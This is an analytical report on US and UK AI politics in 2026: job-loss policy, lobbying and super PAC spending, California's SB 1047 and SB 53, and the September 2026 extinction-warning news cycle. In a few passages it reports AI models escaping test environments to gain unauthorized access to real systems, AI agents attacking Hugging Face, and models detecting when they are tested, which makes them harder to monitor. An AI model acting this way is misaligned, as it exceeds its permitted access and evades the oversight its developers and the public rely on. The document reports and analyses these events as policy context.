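Jobs get attention even though politicians don't know what to do about them. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, said at the event that there was no "robust policy response" to workers' fears yet. Mamo suggested retraining and rules on AI-related layoffs, but conceded it would be hard to tell when automation had caused a layoff.

This difficulty affects most of the proposals. The Center for Humane Technology recommends tax breaks for companies that keep and train their workers, and wants AI companies to pay part of the cost of displacement. A tax break would also reward companies that had never planned to cut jobs. If the government charged employers for layoffs caused by AI, companies that now exaggerate AI's role to please investors would have a reason to deny it.

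Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference when they lose a job and have to take a worse-paid one, whatever caused the loss. Platformer reports that large AI companies are funding a $500 million program to test this and other ideas. A policy that covered half the difference would pay $10,000 a year to a worker whose pay fell from $70,000 to $50,000. Paying that to everyone affected by the cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026 would cost about $1.4 billion a year, almost three times the program's entire budget. Wage insurance also doesn't help graduates whom nobody hires, the group for which the payroll data show the clearest effect.

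The Center for Humane Technology offers candidates more definite proposals on catastrophic risk, including mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. So a lack of remedies that legislators can write into law does not explain why extinction gets less attention than jobs. Victims and organizations probably matter more, and they also help explain why jobs and children did best in tests of short messages about AI.

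Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, objected at the same event to dealing with AI one subject at a time. Penniman understood "the idea of starting with kids" but thought AI was moving too fast for that approach, and wanted a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release. Such an agency might protect children and reduce catastrophic risk, but it would do little to protect jobs, because an AI system that works as intended can still replace people.

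### From fear of replacement to fear of losing control

Many people who dismiss extinction risk do not believe that AI will become very capable, but anyone who expects it to take most jobs already does. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of their future because economies and governments no longer need human work. People who fear being replaced could therefore come to worry about losing control.

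Pew's surveys suggest that the connection is weak. McClain and Park report, by age, whether people are more concerned than excited about AI and whether they expect it to reduce the number of jobs.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
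| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Among adults under 30, general concern about AI and the share expecting job losses both rose sharply. But among people aged 50 to 64, general concern fell by nine points while the share expecting job losses rose slightly. The oldest adults were the most concerned about AI and the least likely to expect job losses, so something else must account for much of their concern. Pew's question about general concern does not mention losing control, so these figures are only indirect evidence.

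The governors' impressions also suggest two separate fears. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told VandeHei and Allen that many people think of AI as "either a science fiction movie or something that is going to take their jobs". Other governors said voters' unease went beyond jobs and power bills to surveillance, fakery and a loss of control.

Even people who fear both job loss and a gradual loss of human control may want different policies for each. Retraining and wage insurance would help workers adjust after AI replaces them, but would not stop the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A law that keeps a human driver in every heavy truck would slow that loss slightly, so people worried about it have some reason to support the Teamsters.

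## How do lobbying and company messages shape the agenda?

AI companies could influence decisions about extinction risk, or they could stop politicians from taking up the subject at all. In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power includes keeping a threatening issue from coming to a vote, as well as winning votes.

Matthew Crenson later found an example in two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago began regulating air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which US Steel had founded and dominated, waited until 1962. The company hardly had to fight, because officials in Gary expected it to object and avoided the subject for years.

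If AI companies had this kind of power over extinction risk, some politicians would want to act on it but hold back for fear of the companies, and the states where the companies are strongest would be the slowest to pass laws. But California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, was the first state whose legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It is harder to find out whether politicians have held back, because nobody records the bills that legislators decided not to write.

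*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by the watchdog group Issue One, reports that the White House intervened to spare the main witnesses, the heads of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, from testifying at a Senate hearing in July 2026. The hearing was about child safety, not extinction risk.

### Lobbying in Washington

More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI at least occasionally. *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), counted 3,570 of them in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The number who mentioned data centers rose from 68 to 406. Companies and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring, and unions, universities and advocacy groups did the rest.

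These counts include anyone whose disclosure forms mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centers even once, and they do not show how many lobbyists worked on catastrophic risk. Tanglis and O'Grady argue that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. By early 2026, Congress had passed no broad law on AI, but it had also declined to override state AI laws, which Bloomberg Government's *The AI Industry Boom* (2026) describes as a dominant subject of lobbying in 2025. A bill can fail at many points in Congress, so lobbyists usually find it easier to stop one than to get one passed.

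Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026). Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, none of which had federal lobbyists four years earlier, spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year before (Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta spent $5.9 million in those months, the most of any large technology company (Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

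Most of the biggest spenders on lobbying want fewer AI rules. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, lists Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that want a federal law to override state AI laws. But Anthropic supports stricter rules than most of its competitors, and Issue One found that it reported spending more on lobbying than OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, $1.97 million compared with $1.2 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

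### Super PACs for and against AI rules

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes money from both sides of the dispute over AI rules.

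| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national law | Stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
| Known funding | $125 million | $40 million from Anthropic |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

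The funding figures come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money to Public First's non-profit arm on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition may not have made much difference, because a group that receives money for its non-election work can spend more of its other income on elections.

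Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against unfriendly candidates in 2024. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that Fairshake also gives small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards friendly politicians and produces a high success rate. In 2026 Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Much of Fairshake's influence depends on politicians fearing it, so losses in close races weaken it more than its overall success rate suggests.

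AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

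*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated an author of the law without electing an opponent of it. The attack may still have frightened legislators in other states who were considering a similar law, but they also learned that the other side might spend nearly twice as much to defend them.

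The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races, and suggested that they had pulled back because the public had turned against AI. The table shows some of the closer races they did spend money on, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

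| Race | Candidate the super PACs favored | What the super PACs wanted | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Light regulation, data centers | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Stronger safeguards | $960,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (Republican) | Stronger safeguards | $857,000 | Lost |
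| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Light regulation | $260,000 | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Stronger safeguards | $600,000 | Won |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Light regulation | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Light regulation | $509,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Stronger safeguards | $274,000 | Won |

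In these seven races, a candidate's party predicts the result much better than which AI network paid for the advertisements. Democrats won six of them, and in Nebraska the Republican beat an independent. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but two of the Republicans it supported also lost.

South Carolina is the best evidence that AI money can hurt the candidate it is meant to help. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. It was a good year for Democrats, so nobody can tell how many votes the nickname won her. Stan reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

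### Advertisements that left out AI

Much of this money paid for advertisements about subjects other than AI. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's network told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA" and voters in Texas that a Republican was a "MAGA warrior". Public First's network also praised Republicans and Democrats in opposite terms.

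An advertisement about Donald Trump does not make voters think about AI, but the candidate it helps knows who paid for it. The spending was therefore better suited to influencing the next Congress than to changing public opinion. Politicians may avoid a subject to keep a donor or escape an attack, which resembles the power that Bachrach and Baratz described.

The same practice limited what safety-minded donors could achieve. Public First could have used its advertisements to warn voters about losing control of AI, but it ran them on other subjects. That may have been a better way to win a seat, since extinction does poorly in tests of short messages, but it did nothing to draw attention to extinction risk.

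### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Two California bills, both written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, show what companies can do once catastrophic risk is on the agenda. The first, SB 1047, covered AI models that took more than $100 million and 10²⁶ calculations to train. It dealt with disasters such as an AI-assisted attack that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage.

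OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Their side made several arguments:

- The bill would slow innovation and drive AI companies out of California. This was weaker than it sounded, because the bill applied to any company that did business in the state, wherever it was based.
- AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Congress, however, had passed no law on it.
- Developers could not be responsible for what strangers did with models that anyone can download and modify. This was a real difficulty, and Wiener changed the bill so that developers only had to be able to shut down copies they controlled.
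- The dangers were speculative, and the bill would regulate a technology when it should regulate harmful uses.

Wiener made larger concessions in August 2024, some at Anthropic's request. He dropped a planned state agency for advanced AI, removed criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

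Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 they recommended making companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed that approach. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it. The table compares the version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom with the law he signed a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
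| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million |

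If a model's computing power cost $1 billion, the largest fine under SB 1047 would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. But SB 53 still deals explicitly with loss of control, requiring developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them or escapes their control.

Industry pressure probably helped move California from SB 1047, a bill that could have stopped a dangerous release, to SB 53, a law that mostly requires disclosure. It did not keep catastrophic risk off the state's agenda. We can't be sure how much of the change was due to lobbying, because some academics with no AI company to protect also opposed SB 1047, and the experts who favored disclosure gave their own reasons. Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, but SB 53 also concentrates on large models, so that objection can't fully explain his change of mind.

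### The attempt to override state laws

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would burden AI companies, especially small ones, and help China catch up. Opponents replied that Congress had no federal rules to replace the state ones.

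This proposal comes closer than anything in California to keeping an issue off the agenda. Almost all American legislation on catastrophic risk has come from states, so if states couldn't enforce AI laws and Congress didn't pass any, people worried about extinction would have nowhere to take a bill.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban despite the lobbying, for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who led the final effort to remove it, was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers. Laws on catastrophic risk survived because the ban would also have overridden much more popular laws.

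Supporters of preemption may have learned from this defeat. The exemption for child safety laws in President Trump's December 2025 order removes one of the most popular reasons to vote against preemption, but still leaves laws such as SB 53 open to being overridden. Lobbyists began to concentrate on Congress after the White House published its plan for national AI rules in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026).

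### Are the companies' warnings sincere?

AI companies also affect the agenda by what they say in public. Several of their leaders are competing to build AI while warning that it could cause a catastrophe, and many people doubt their motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Critics suspect that large AI companies exaggerate the danger to obtain rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

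Altman gave critics some reason for this suspicion in 2023, when he suggested to the Senate that the government license the most powerful AI models. A license can protect the companies that already have one. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year, which would be surprising if it wanted regulation to shut out its rivals.

The charge fits SB 53 poorly too. Its main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens the leading companies and spares start-ups. The law did give Anthropic a commercial advantage, because Anthropic already published safety plans and the law forced its large competitors to do the same. But spreading that safety practice to other companies is also what supporters say the law does.

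Some critics also call the warnings hype. In a 2023 essay for Undark, the law professor Ryan Calo wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing", because a technology that could end humanity must be extremely powerful. Businesses and governments that hear this may fear being left behind. Calo also thought it cost companies much less to discuss a distant threat than to fix the bias and errors in their existing products. But he thought most of the people who signed that year's extinction statement were genuinely worried.

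Schneier and Sanders apply the argument to both super PAC networks in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026). They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic profit from the "mystique" of products so powerful that controlling them is the world's most important challenge. They call the companies' dispute over safety "more marketing than principled concern" and urge campaigners to talk about corporate power instead. If campaigners take that advice, distrust of AI companies will push extinction risk further down the agenda, even among people who want to regulate those companies.

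One objection to calling extinction warnings marketing is that telling customers a product might kill them is a strange way to sell it. Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that tobacco and energy companies instead played down the dangers of their products. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and years before it had anything to sell. Some of the best-known warnings also come from people without a company to promote, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger.

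The warnings seem to have been poor marketing to the general public. Nathaniel Persily, the Stanford law professor, said that executives' warnings had reinforced people's anxieties about AI, and Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, complained that executives predicted disruption without explaining how AI would benefit ordinary people (Mills). Investors and generals may react differently. An investor could find a dangerously powerful technology more attractive than a harmless one, so even a sincere warning that alarms the public could help a company raise money.

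### How distrust affects the message

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% held both views. Distrust of these leaders evidently does not stop people from worrying, and it may make some worry more.

Distrust seems to make executives' warnings less persuasive, since quotations from executives failed to convince conservatives in the Engagious focus groups. Some people, including Calo, Schneier and Sanders, hear such warnings as advertisements for AI's power. It is unknown how many ordinary voters do, and the focus groups do not show this, because conservatives might have rejected the quotations for other reasons.

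Distrust has also divided people who take extinction seriously. The Center for AI Safety organized the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed. In November 2026, it organized another that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers objected that Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promises to pause on its own if the danger grew too great. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

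Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. That may be true, but every company in the race can say something similar, and outsiders can't easily check which of them mean it. The dispute is awkward for campaigners because Anthropic is the largest known donor to their side. A politician who supports strict rules on catastrophic risk can expect opponents to say that an AI company paid for the idea.

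### Why money can't explain the whole gap

Money alone doesn't explain which AI issues reach the agenda, since data centers reached it even though the industry tried hard to defend them. Axios' *The new existential threat to AI* reports that OpenAI courted state and local officials, and that Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in communities where it owns or plans data centers. Opponents still won nearly all of November's local contests, and AI executives and Republicans privately admitted to Axios that they couldn't find a message that changed people's minds quickly enough.

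The industry can lobby more easily on extinction risk than on data centers. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business gets its way most often on technical subjects that voters aren't following. Extinction risk is one of these in practice, since few people who worry about it could say what SB 53 requires. A legislator can agree to a company's request to remove an audit requirement without losing any votes, but an official can't approve a data center as safely when hundreds of angry residents are at the hearing.

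Lobbying probably affects the content of laws on catastrophic risk more than it affects how many people think about extinction. Lobbyists take advantage of the public's low attention to the risk and may help to prolong it, because a weak law gives the news media less to cover than a fight over whether a company may release its next model. But the industry also spent money to oppose restrictions on data centers, so its spending can't explain why data centers became a popular cause and extinction risk did not.

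## What happened when extinction warnings reached the front pages?

In the second week of September 2026, warnings that AI could kill everyone became one of the biggest news stories in the United States. The story began when a little-known researcher resigned. Within a week, the leaders of four major AI companies had called for slower development and President Trump had called the danger a hoax. By the end of November, Trump had set up a task force on AI and Britain's prime minister was seeking an international agreement to keep AI under human control, but voters' priorities had hardly changed.

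### How issues gain and lose attention

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, experts know about a problem but the public ignores it. Then something dramatic alarms people, who feel confident that the government can fix the problem. They lose interest as they realize what a solution would cost, and their attention moves to another issue. Downs added that agencies created during the alarm often outlast it, so the problem usually still gets some attention.

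In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that push a neglected problem onto the political agenda. By his definition, they are also rare, they cause harm or could have, and officials and the public learn of them at about the same time. For example, Congress had argued for years over an oil pollution law, but passed one in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska.

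John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why many alarming events lead to no government action. Governments tend to act when officials recognize a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favorable, for instance because the national mood has changed. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window and observed that it usually closes quickly.

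### The open letters of 2023

The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023 alarmed officials more than the public. Britain held an AI safety summit within months, but online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, so most people may never have reached Downs's stage of alarm. The warnings also lacked a focusing event, because no AI system had yet done anything like what they described.

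The letters also lacked a convincing policy, according to Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. AI models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and Amodei compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei is not a neutral judge, because his own company would have had to stop work.

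Governments then turned to other aspects of AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But the institute kept testing advanced models, as Downs would have expected, and in November 2026 it briefed the prime minister on the growing risks.

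### Coxon's resignation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

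The hacks only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and unusual, but nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the attack on Hugging Face.

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward superintelligence, and that AI's own developers sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen reported 142 million views after about 36 hours, and Forlini (2026) reported more than 150 million as of Thursday afternoon.

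Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but that figure is probably a count of views rather than people. X can count several views from one person, and someone counted as a view may not have read the whole post.

Coxon told a reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would cut corners under pressure, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also said that models now routinely detect when researchers are testing them, which makes them harder to monitor.

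People still working at Anthropic then supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

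Politicians from both parties had responded by Wednesday afternoon. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas who usually stresses beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, renewed a push for a bipartisan law on an AI "kill switch".

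Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, arranged a briefing for senators the following week. He had already proposed a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence. The ban addresses the extinction warning more directly because it would prohibit the system people fear, while the moratorium would limit the computing power available for all AI. But the ban would be harder to enforce. Developers can't know exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, so regulators would probably have to limit something they can measure, such as the computing power used in training.

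The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) overstated how much the post changed. It credited the post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together on one bill, which years of hearings had supposedly failed to do. Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already introduced a bill on catastrophic risk with a Democratic co-sponsor a year earlier.

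### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei called for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a group of AI agents had pursued a goal with what he considered fanatical devotion in the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

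Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination would need government support because it could otherwise be illegal.
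- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, although verifying that everyone complied would be difficult.

Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that development should slow down. Training would continue under this plan. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours between the first endorsement and the last.

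The companies gave up little by agreeing to slow down while nobody had said how slow the pace should be. The firmest commitment was to admit evaluators, which Altman also promised to do. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, also quotes a critic, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic and end open-source AI. However, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models, possibly including Anthropic's own.

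### Trump's path from "hoax" to guardrails

President Trump rejected the warnings on Monday, September 14. In a series of posts described in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centers, and argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Stocks slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower AI buildout, an early sign of the costs that, in Downs's account, tend to cool public enthusiasm for solving a problem.

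Two weeks later, Trump invited the companies to the White House. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for four layers of checks on AI companies, including outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

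On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". He used the new term as praise, but in the extinction debate, superintelligence means AI that does not yet exist and may be impossible to control.

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that its leaders are national intelligence director Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition. Trump said the force would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

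In early November, Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19, however, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Trump's public statements therefore changed a lot, with much less change in what he was willing to require. He had a political reason to soften his language before the midterms, because two-thirds of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI.

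### Burnham and Amodei in November

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said on September 22 that he would use his country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker an AI agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plan as an attempt to present Britain as an honest broker.

Burnham set out more of the plan in remarks to a parliamentary committee on November 30. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his warning that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. He called this a "dangerous tipping point", because AI could then improve itself in ways that people might not understand or be able to control. He wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" with four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents,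 independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and AI benefits the public.

In the published remarks, Burnham spoke about loss of control but did not mention extinction. He connected loss of control to a recent cyberattack on the ministry that pays Britain's welfare benefits, and said AI tools had apparently made the attack possible. The attack was a familiar kind of harm to an institution that millions of people depend on. But it is weak evidence about loss of control, since criminals can use an AI tool that does exactly what they ask.

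The AI Security Institute gave more direct evidence in a letter it published the same afternoon at Burnham's request. The institute warned of "significant limitations" in today's techniques for keeping AI safe, and added that nobody can yet reliably show that these techniques would hold up on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

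In a second essay published that day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits.

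Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this does not go far enough. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

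### Why this warning spread

People more prominent than Coxon had already given similar warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares several of them, including Geoffrey Hinton's when he left Google in 2023. The table shows two earlier resignations also announced on X. The higher figure for Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, comes from The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. The figures for opposition to data centers come from Heatmap's polling.

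| Resignation | Views on X | Voters opposed to a data center nearby | OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed hacks by their models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Little polling yet | No |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in two days, later more than 7 million | About half | No |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 150 million in two days | Three-quarters | Yes |

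Seniority can't explain the difference, because Leike and Sharma had both led teams and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic stock, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still owned part of OpenAI. But this financial sacrifice doesn't explain the difference either, because he described it in an interview on Wednesday, when the post already had more than 100 million views.

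Support from colleagues still in their jobs came early enough to help, and it countered the objection that a disappointed employee was exaggerating. But the July letter never became as famous, even though far more insiders backed it, some of them much more senior. It asked for tools to pace development, which was milder than claiming that everyone could die, so the comparison suggests that blunt language also mattered.

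Lichtenberg mainly argues that anger about data centers had prepared the public for the warnings. When Hinton resigned, people were still marveling at ChatGPT. Opposition to data centers became a majority view around the time of Sharma's resignation, and was much larger by September. The timing fits this explanation, but it fits the AI hacks and the approaching election equally well, and three resignations are too few to separate their effects. Opponents of data centers also rarely mention AI safety when pollsters ask for their reasons. The backlash may have mattered less by preparing the public than by making politicians and editors alert to any story about AI.

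Chance probably contributed as well. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so we can't tell from the number of views whether Coxon is right.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much a cascade can depend on one person. Suppose 100 people might share a post. One will share it whatever happens, another once one person has shared it, another once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up sharing it. But if the person who was waiting for one share waits for two instead, the post stops after a single share, even though nobody else has changed. Two similar warnings can therefore reach very different numbers of people.

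*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that some of Trump's allies, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts, suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. Groups worried about AI do have wealthy donors, and some may have promoted the post. But coordination would not explain why Cruz, who shares much of Trump's view of the race with China, also called the danger frightening.

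The most likely explanation combines several of these. The hacks made the warning more believable, colleagues confirmed that its author was not alone, and the backlash gave politicians a reason to respond. Coxon's post, rather than another one that autumn, may then have become the famous one by luck.

### Did the attention last?

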